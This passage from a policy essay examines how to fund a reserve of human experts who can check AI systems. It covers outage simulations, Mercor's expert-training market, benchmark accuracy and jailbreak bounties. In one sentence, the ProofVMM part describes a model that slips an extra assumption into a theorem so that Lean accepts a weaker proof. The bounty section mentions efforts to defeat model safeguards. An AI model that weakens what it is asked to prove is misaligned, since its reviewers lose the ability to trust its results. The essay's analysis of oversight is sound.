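An organisation can close some of the gap more cheaply. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% during the outage, the requirement for catching 90% of errors drops from 8.31 to 4.26. It can also bring in a second checker, delay the decisions, or shut the service down until the checker is back. If it shuts the service down, it may need no human reserve, though a chatbot company can do this more easily than a hospital.

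### Liability, subsidies and mandates

The simulation contains two separate reasons for a small reserve, and they call for different remedies.

One reason organisations keep too few practised checkers is that other people suffer the harm from missed errors. If the organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. If it bears less than about 3.4%, it never invests in human capability. Liability is the natural remedy, because it makes the organisation pay for the harm it now passes on. A subsidy for practice could also raise the reserve, but it would shift the cost to taxpayers, and the funder would have to work out the right amount.

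The other reason, which applies even when the organisation bears all the harm, is that minimising expected cost gives little weight to rare events. A fully accountable organisation can therefore still fall below a fixed floor, such as catching at least half of all errors at any time. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker bears the full harm and catches 21.5% of errors. Liability won't raise that to 50% unless the organisation has to pay for more harm than it causes. The government would have to mandate the floor, or a funder would have to pay for it.

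Gan and Gan estimate from the simulation that such a floor would add nothing to the costs of organisations with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already hold enough capability. With the best checker, it would add about 15%. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm would resist more, since the floor would raise its own costs by nearly twice as much in absolute terms. A subsidy to meet the floor would therefore have to grow as the checkers improved, while the people paying for it saw fewer and fewer errors getting through.

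A floor may not be worth the money. Its main advantage is that nobody has to estimate how often rare outages will happen, and it also protects against attackers who wait for one. But a mandate has to set a detection level and require tests of it. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people, yet it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Paying for training hours would also fail to maintain competence if the hours didn't improve anyone's scores.

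### The missing junior loop

An organisation in this model can add to its reserve by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, but a whole profession can't. If every hospital met its minimum reserve by recruiting from other hospitals, this would raise fees without adding experts.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the supply of experts across the economy. They describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts. In their equation, the stock of human experience changes at the rate

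δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

where S is the existing stock, E is time in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work, and γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice. A fraction d of the stock disappears in each period, while δ sets the overall speed of learning.

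The equation multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and beginners lose three quarters of their routine work, they gain expertise at half the old rate and would need four times as much education to make up for it. With no practice, they gain no expertise, however much education they get. That conclusion comes from the form of the equation, which Catalini and colleagues chose rather than estimated. As evidence they cite the fall in employment of young workers in exposed occupations, but that fall has several possible causes.

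Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a remedy. AI may be good at providing it, since it can generate thousands of realistic cases and give feedback on each one. But if σ is 0.5, a trainee needs two hours in the simulator to replace one hour at work, and someone has to pay for those hours. A junior lawyer's employer can pay her from what clients pay for her document review, but no client pays for simulated work. The paper calls this a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", and it is probably the paper's clearest reason for a new source of funding.

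Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse". When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data for the system that may replace them. Experts as a group might do better by withholding their corrections, but each one has a reason to take the fee, since someone else will sell the same knowledge if she refuses. Payment for expert feedback could therefore support experts in the short run but shorten their careers. They want governments to treat verification as a public good and to make companies liable for the rare, severe failures of the systems they deploy.

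### If models already beat the experts

Keeping a reserve of checkers may waste money if experts have little left to add. Experts score about 65% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the leading model scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox. The top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking was 95.45% in September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

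The comparison is unfair to the experts in two ways. Margondai and colleagues note that the experts' score rises to 74% when mistakes that the experts later recognised are excluded. Models also usually take the "Diamond" version, which contains only questions that the expert validators had answered correctly, so the experts' 65% comes from a different set of questions. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap but not close it, because models have clearly overtaken most experts on this kind of question.

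Models may be better at finding errors too. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a company's finding that unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while its automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. There were no planted errors to check these results against, so some of the difference could be false alarms.

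The simulation supports much of this objection, because people add almost nothing while an excellent checker is working. The case for a reserve depends on whether people can still catch errors when the AI is wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found little sign of this. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of their questions correctly, and a system that chose between its answers and people's, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the system could not identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the model was least sure, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not improve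 significantly where the model was wrong. However, the participants were recruited online and had no particular expertise in the graduate-level science or other subjects tested, so the study is a better guide to what untrained reviewers can add than to what a practised virologist can.

Expertise gives some protection against bad advice. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time, so a hospital that paid only for experience would get less protection than it expected.

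The form of the AI's help also matters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. An assistant that cited the relevant documents made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. AI-written explanations made them faster but worse at spotting wrong answers, and retrieved passages from the source were a better compromise. Redesigning the tools in this way would be cheaper than training more experts, and a funder should probably try it first.

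Models are also weaker in work without a single right answer. On the European business decisions in *EuroExec* (2026), human experts met the standard on more than 90% of questions and the best models on about half. However, human experts also did the grading and may have preferred answers like their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

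A reserve's value depends less on whether people or models are better on average than on whether they miss different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second AI reviewer may therefore add less new evidence than a second person would, even if it is the better reviewer. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument about using AI to check AI, since systems trained in similar ways may miss the same errors.

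However, the overlap is far from total. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so a buyer could gain a lot by combining models before paying for any people. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers. The study also did not measure false alarms, so we can't calculate d′ for any of the systems.

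### Mathematics has a proof checker

Computers can check some mathematical work completely. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of an argument. No group of experts could have read it in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof about a day later, after several independently written checking programs had accepted it. One took less than half an hour, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

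Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one that people care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Newer claims often lack a vetted statement. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, audited ten formal projects from a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Five were marked as proved with no gaps, but only three of these established the full claim, while two covered special cases. In a simple example they give, a theorem should hold for all numbers from zero upwards, but a model can add the assumption that the numbers are at least one, and Lean will accept the proof of this weaker theorem.

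Models can help to compare the statements, but they sometimes approve bad formal statements and reject good ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's positive verdicts were wrong because the formal statement was too weak. GPT-6 Sol never approved a bad statement, but it recognised only 52.4% of the good ones. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which runs to almost two million lines, similarly relies on software to check the proof and on people to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

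So mathematics may need only a modest reserve of people who are very good at reading definitions, but medicine, law and biology have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers research problems that have no reliable automatic test, where AI can produce possible solutions faster than experts can review them. It proposes an AI filter that removes bad solutions while limiting how many good ones it rejects, so that experts have fewer to read. This can let a small reserve handle more work, but the experts must still judge the remaining solutions, and in a hospital they may have to do so before the patient's outcome is known.

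## Mercor and the hourly market for expert AI training work

AI developers already pay for expert judgement on a large scale, mostly by the hour and through intermediaries that recruit specialists, give them tasks and deliver the results. One of the biggest is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. This market pays many experts well for the hours they work but nothing to stay available between projects, and most of the money seems to go into making models more capable. More elaborate funding mechanisms are therefore worth considering, because the hourly market may not keep enough doctors, lawyers and biologists in practice.

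### One project, from order to cancellation

Josh Dzieza's (2026) feature for The Verge and New York Magazine draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. In the typical project it describes, a developer finds that its model is weak in a subject such as chemistry and orders data from an intermediary, which then looks for chemists. A worker Dzieza calls Katya had found that AI was automating much of the work in content marketing. She joined Mercor for a similar project in copywriting. An AI interviewer questioned her by video about her CV. She then signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed software that monitored her computer.

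Hundreds of people were already writing prompts, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On some projects the developer wants only prompts that its model gets wrong, so the worker has to find a failure before writing the rubric. Katya's managers never told her which developer she was working for.

When a batch is large enough, the intermediary delivers it and pauses the project while the developer checks how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the intermediary's quoted price is too low, and it makes up the difference by cutting pay or allowing less time per task. The developer may also decide it has enough data or switch to another supplier. Katya had been counting on the money from her project to rent an apartment. The project paused two days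 after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

Most of the loss falls on the contractors. The developer keeps the data and stops buying. The intermediary loses its recruitment spending and its cut of the future hours, but it owes the contractors nothing for those hours. The contractors also get no sick pay, health insurance or unemployment benefit. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that developers keep the intermediaries uninformed too, and that the intermediaries "don't really make promises to people".

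This is an odd way to share the risk, since the developer decides whether to cancel and can best afford the cost. Suppose 300 people work 20 hours a week at $85 an hour. Giving them two weeks' pay if the project is cancelled would cost about $1 million, and Dzieza reports that the intermediaries compete for contracts worth at least $10 million. Developers don't have to offer cancellation pay because far more people apply than the projects can use. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

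### What Mercor takes in and what experts receive

The best figures come from financial documents that The Information, a technology news site, saw in July 2026. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Some of that money went to employees selling their shares. Mercor has not said how much, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

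Sources disagree about how fast Mercor is growing. In its original report, The Information wrote that the $614 million for six months of 2026 was "up 70% from all of last year", which puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $361 million. 茄子 describes the same 70% as year-on-year growth, which would mean that Mercor took in about $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone.

Year-on-year growth of only 70% is hard to believe. According to Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million at the end of 2025. Sacra also compares the $614 million with revenue for the whole of 2025. Real year-on-year growth must have been far above 70%. Even if Mercor had earned half of its 2025 revenue by the end of June, growth would have been 240%.

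Two thirds of $614 million is $409 million, or about $2.3 million a day over the 181 days. This fits the Bloomberg figure, cited by Moneywise, of more than $2 million a day. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that Mercor was paying out just over $1.5 million a day in autumn 2025, so daily payments had risen by about half. They have probably risen a lot more since. Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $3 billion at the end of October 2026, and two thirds of that would be $5.5 million a day.

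Sacra reports average pay of more than $85 an hour and more than 30,000 active contractors a week. At $85 an hour, $409 million buys about 4.8 million hours of work, or 185,000 hours a week. That is about six hours a week per contractor, or the equivalent of some 4,600 full-time jobs in total. The pay and headcount figures date from different times, so the true average per contractor could easily be four hours a week or nine.

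Six hours a week may be close to ideal for a practising physician, because it leaves the rest of the week for patients. But it can't replace a career, since at $85 an hour it pays about $27,000 a year before tax, even if the work continues all year.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gives a much larger number in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), where he writes of more than five million experts in its network getting paid to train AI models. The $409 million split among five million people would come to $82 each, so the great majority must have signed up and done little or no work.

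### The forecast margin and the experts' share

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. 茄子 reports that Mercor's was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Contractors' pay is the main direct cost, so experts can receive at most the share of revenue that is not gross margin.

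| Period | Gross margin | Most that experts could receive from each $100 a customer spends |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | $73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $67 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 46% | $54 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 56% | $44 |

From mid-2026 to 2030, the experts' maximum share would fall by about a third. Customers would then have to spend 52% more for experts as a group to earn the same amount. That increase is small compared with Mercor's recent growth, so total payments to experts could still rise a great deal.

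Hourly pay might not fall either. Mercor attributes the forecast partly to changes in its mix of business, and its website advertises off-the-shelf data. If Mercor pays an expert $67 for an hour's work and sells the result to two customers for $100 each, its margin is 66.5% and the expert's rate is unchanged, but the customers' $200 has bought one hour of expert work instead of two. Mercor could also reach its target by paying $44 for the hour, which would be worse for the supply of experts because the work would be less attractive as well as scarcer.

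### Dependence on a few developers

Foundation-model companies accounted for about $560 million of the half-year's revenue. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a column in The Information points out the risk if one of them switches to a rival. Meta, another large customer, stopped using Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*) and had not returned by July. Contractors on Meta's projects had no part in the breach, and five contractors have sued Mercor because the breach may have exposed their personal data.

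Mercor told investors that it expects to earn more revenue from start-ups and large ordinary companies than from foundation-model companies by 2028, and less than a third of its revenue from foundation-model companies by 2030. It already lists Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the finance company Ramp as customers. A wider customer base would make experts' work less dependent on a few developers' training plans. But these projections come from fundraising material, and the shift has barely begun.

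### Advertised pay in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the platforms' public job boards. Between 7 November and 4 December 2026, the median for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. The table gives the lowest and highest medians among the platforms. The figures for the four professions include roles in all countries, which explains some of the gaps.

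| Work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and AI safety (open to US residents) | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

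Individual advertisements offer higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physics specialists $170 and software engineers up to $120.

These are advertised rates, and earnings can be much lower. Someone who works six hours a week at $90 an hour for half the year earns about $14,000. Contractors also do unpaid work. Mercor's monitoring software can mark time as unproductive, and Mercor may then deduct it from a worker's pay. When a task ran over its target time, one of Dzieza's interviewees turned the software off and kept working for free.

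Another, a retail specialist, had her target time per task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If someone in her position still needed eight hours but was paid for three and a half, an advertised $90 an hour would come to about $39. She instead asked chatbots to help her write the prompts, although the data companies forbid this. So time pressure can discourage experts, and it may also mean that the developer no longer gets the independent human judgement it paid for.

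### Sudden stops and idle time

A screenwriter told Dzieza that for five weeks Mercor kept saying a project was about to begin. When the tasks arrived, often in the evening, she dropped everything to get some before they ran out. In another first-person account, *I Work in Hollywood*, the writer saw a project's chat channels and documents disappear within a couple of hours of its end. A team leader had told the writer to treat the work as a bonus and not rely on it.

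In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited thousands of them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. This was not expert work, though one of the people doing it was a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual business.

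Conditions at rival companies look similar. Surge AI was worth $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and it advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals among its experts. Workers on its platform, Data Annotation Tech, often learn that the company has dropped them only when they log in and find no tasks. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Workers have sued Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI for treating them as independent contractors while controlling them like employees, and Scale AI was settling by March 2026.

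This system depends on an oversupply of workers. AI interviews cost the companies little and idle contractors cost them nothing, so they have reason to recruit many more people than they need. In one sense, this gives developers a free reserve of experts, since they can find hundreds of chemists within days. But nobody pays those chemists to keep up their chemistry between projects, and the ones with the best alternatives may be the first to stop responding to offers.

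These accounts come from journalism and may overrepresent people with a grievance. Some workers do well. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice who takes Mercor projects in slow months and finds them rewarding. The work probably helps sustain her legal career by smoothing her income, but experts who have lost their main work bear the full risk when projects pause.

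### How much of the money buys oversight

A rubric can be used to check a model or to train it to do a job. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to train models for Wall Street's entry-level work (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025). Two Axios journalists describe the whole market as a rush to make AI "do for free what junior employees do now". Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that developers are teaching models to use customer-service software and Cerner's health records. Foody writes that the labs want models that do "economically valuable work".

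This suggests that most of the money goes toward making models more capable, though none of the companies seems to publish a breakdown. Some of the work improves both capability and safety. For example, writing a prompt that defeats a model is a small piece of red-teaming, and a developer that trains the failure away gets a product that is safer and easier to sell.

The hourly market also gives experts little freedom to report bad news, even when it pays for real checking. An independent evaluation can persuade a hospital not to buy a chatbot, but findings in the hourly market go to the developer, which can do as it likes with them. Workers may describe a project only in general terms, and if they discover who the client is, they may not tell even their colleagues. A physician who found that a chatbot recommended lethal doses would probably break her contract by warning anyone outside the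 project.

### Simulated workplaces as a substitute

In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for use as reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings in which a model practises a task and gets automatic feedback on whether it succeeded. In a copy of an accounting system, for example, a program could check whether the model posted an invoice to the right account. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some settings.

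An expert who needs six minutes to grade an attempt would take 1,000 hours to grade 10,000 of them. If she could instead write a reliable automatic test in 40 hours, the developer would need 96% less of her time. The developer might spend the savings on tests for other tasks, so total demand for experts might fall by less than 96%, or not at all.

For now, experts also help build the simulations. On some Mercor projects, lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. Another team then looks for tasks a model can't do with these documents and writes the rubrics.

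Buying real company documents may be cheaper than hiring experts. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) reports on a company that sells developers real company records for training AI agents. Its revenue is about 3% of Sacra's latest estimate for Mercor. Sacra describes a theory that banks and law firms will refuse to share their internal data with AI developers, so developers must hire the firms' former employees. OOAK's sales suggest that at least some companies will sell their records.

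Automatic tests work best where software can recognise success. A database entry can't show whether a chatbot gave the warfarin patient good advice. Mercor maintains that human experts are irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, which is plausible, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Simulations will probably take over routine grading first, which would leave less work for junior doctors than for experienced ones.

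### The companies' case that demand will grow

Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Better models can attempt more kinds of work, and each kind needs its own tests. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and every company also has its own systems, policies and standards, which a general model can't have learned in advance.

The recent past supports this. By Sacra's figures, Mercor's annualised revenue grew about 87-fold between the end of 2024 and October 2026, while models were improving quickly. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that the payroll company Deel counted more than 70,000 people training AI systems at over 600 organisations, and that demand for the role rose by 283% in 2025. In an otherwise gloomy column about AI and jobs, Advisor Perspectives calls AI trainers a clear example of new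 work created by AI.

But total demand can grow while demand in a particular field disappears. Mercor can grow by recruiting from another profession, but a linguist can't easily become a doctor. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, wrote rubrics steadily for a year. In late 2025 the models became so hard to defeat that his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The same happened to everyone else on the project, and the project ended. He then found openings only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and went five months without work.

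Testing AI systems for ordinary companies might last longer. A bank has a reason to test again whenever it changes its software, policies or AI supplier, so the same experts could be useful year after year. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures has invested in Mercor, expects such companies to become bigger buyers as free-to-adapt models get good enough to build on. This testing would also be closer to oversight than most current work, since the bank wants to know whether it can trust the system.

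### Who pays for beginners

No buyer in this market appears to pay for anyone to become a doctor, a lawyer or a biologist. The platforms teach people to do their tasks, but plaintiffs suing the platforms describe the tasks as a new kind of work that exists only there.

Handshake AI comes closest to an exception. It grew out of a job-search site for people starting their careers, and it offers AI projects to students and graduates as well as professionals. In August 2025, the site reported that job postings had fallen more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen 26%. AI projects can help a graduate pay the rent while looking for a first job, but they don't provide supervised practice in a profession, and some have little to do with the worker's field. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist describes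 being paid by the task to anonymise images and identify languages.

Rates of $180 an hour are also unlikely to draw many students into medicine when projects last only weeks or months. The work may not help people get their next job either. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers can't prove what they have done, so they can't use it to ask for more. A young lawyer who had spent a year finding errors in AI-drafted contracts could tell a law firm little more than that she had provided legal expertise to an AI company.

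## Humanity's Last Exam: paying experts by prize

Experts who train models by the hour usually come away with nothing to show a future employer. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of AI systems built from experts' questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI instead offered contributors a small chance of prize money and the possibility of being named on the paper. About 1,000 people contributed. Their questions were hard for the models of the time, but the organisers paid very little for each hour of work, and a worrying share of the official answers may be wrong.

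The finished test has 2,500 short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Examples include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that one hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026).

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000. Half went to the 50 questions the organisers judged best, at $5,000 each, and half to the next 500, at $500 each. Anyone who got a question into the test could also become a co-author.

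The submission system first tested each contributor's question on several AI models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and its writer could improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose from the questions with good ratings. Reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

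### What a question earned

| Stage | Number | Average share of the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | $7 |
| Questions that defeated the models and went to reviewers | 13,000 | $38 |
| Questions in an early version of the test | 3,000 | $167 |
| Questions in the final version | 2,500 | $200 |

The 3,000 figure comes from an early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably repeat tries at the same question, so $38 is a better estimate of what a finished submission was worth than $7.

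Payments were more uneven than these averages suggest. At most 550 questions won prizes, so at least 78% of the final set won no money. A question that the models had failed to answer correctly had about a 4% chance of winning.

If writing such a question took four hours, which is a guess, the 13,000 questions took 52,000 hours. At $90 an hour, the going rate for mathematics and science on the AI training platforms in late 2026, they would have cost $4.7 million, about nine times what the organisers paid.

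*EternalMath* (2026), which generates mathematics problems automatically from research results, cites the prize pool as a sign that expert labour is expensive. But the pool measures only what the organisers spent. The contributors, or the universities paying their salaries, bore most of the cost.

Authorship helps explain why contributors took part. It costs the organisers almost nothing, and an academic can list it in every job application. It also became more valuable than contributors could have expected when *Nature* published the study in January 2026. A family doctor or a practising lawyer would benefit much less from it. As one would expect, the contributors were mainly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

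### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers and audited the test in July 2025. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse took the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images and checked the official answers with its literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

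One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas, may not be noble, and hardly counts as terrestrial matter. The models answered incorrectly, but the question was more a riddle than a test of chemistry.

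FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the test for its wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the few minutes reviewers spent on each question. FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

In a revised version of the paper, Phan and colleagues reported their own checks, in which experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if a single expert's dissent made a question disputed, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two sides therefore comes from how many experts have to object. Even the organisers' lower figure is high for a test meant to measure models at the limits of human knowledge.

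### How the filter concentrated mistakes

A filter that keeps questions models fail will also keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model's correct answer won't match the official one. This matters even if the contributors were careful and honest.

The paper's counts show how strong the effect could be. If 18% of the 13,000 surviving questions had wrong answers, and nearly every question with a wrong answer survived the filter, then about 2,340 of the 70,000 attempts, or 3.3%, were wrong to begin with. By the same calculation, a starting error rate of 5.4% would produce FutureHouse's 29%. These starting rates would be respectable for difficult material that experts wrote in their spare time. The calculation treats each attempt as a separate question, and assumes that reviewers rejected questions with right and wrong answers at the same rate and that models never made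 the same mistake as the writer.

A fixed fee with the same filter would have let in the same mistakes, but the prize also gave contributors a reason not to check their answers. A biologist who found and corrected a mistake in her answer might discover that the models could answer the question after all, and so lose her chance at $5,000.

The organisers could have weakened this incentive by holding back part of each prize until a second expert had independently reached the same answer. That would have taken far more than five minutes per question. Red-teaming funders also pay for failures, so an expert has to confirm that each reported failure is real, and a prize for finding failures doesn't pay for that work.

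### Model scores

The filter also makes the first scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025, but both had been used to select the questions, so they were bound to do badly. Scores then rose quickly. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools. The leading models of December 2026 are at least a generation newer, so 37.5% is best treated as a minimum for current scores.

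If the disputed 15% to 18% of official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 82% to 85%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes.

### FrontierMath's payments per problem

Epoch AI instead paid for each problem in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Its job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and full-time contributors also received $2,000 a month. More than 60 mathematicians took part. Even the lowest fee was more than the average payment for an accepted question in Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath's writers knew they would be paid.

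Payment per problem did not prevent errors either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Epoch AI may have corrected minor faults that an auditor would have let pass, so these figures don't show that FrontierMath was less accurate than Humanity's Last Exam. But they suggest that the difficulty of the material matters at least as much as the form of payment. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking one properly is expensive.

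The two tests also differ less than they seem to, because FrontierMath used prizes too. Scientific American reported that at a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. These prizes were for problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and they rewarded model failures just as Humanity's Last Exam did.

To find out how well people do on such problems, Epoch AI ran the *FrontierMath competition*, which combined the two forms of payment. It promised every participant $150 for four and a half hours of work, or $33 an hour, and shared another $10,000 among the best performers. Losers were still paid, though well below what a mathematician could earn on a training platform.

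FrontierMath also shows that an expert's independence depends on who is paying. OpenAI funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the company can see 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier and their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20 so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems the company has seen.

### Bounties for safety failures

Software companies have long paid bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. AI developers now pay them for safety failures too. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of test questions. OpenAI's set had ten questions about biological and chemical risks. The first team to get through all ten with several methods could earn $10,000, and OpenAI could give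 smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a similar result in May 2025.

These rules reward experts for reporting flaws, but the developer decides whether a finding qualifies, and under an agreement like OpenAI's, the finder can't warn the public. Rewards for the first success also do little for someone who works just as hard but finds the same flaw second.

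Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 gives an idea of what prizes pay. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and four of them shared $55,000. That is about $15 per hour worked, a sixth of the $90 median for red-teaming on the training platforms. Everyone else earned nothing, although Anthropic also learned something about the strength of its safeguards from their failed attempts.

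### A century of medals for farm machinery

Economists have better data on prizes for farm machinery than on prizes for AI evaluation. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. The Society usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and what it would pay. Inventors submitted 15,032 machines and implements, of which 1,986 won awards.

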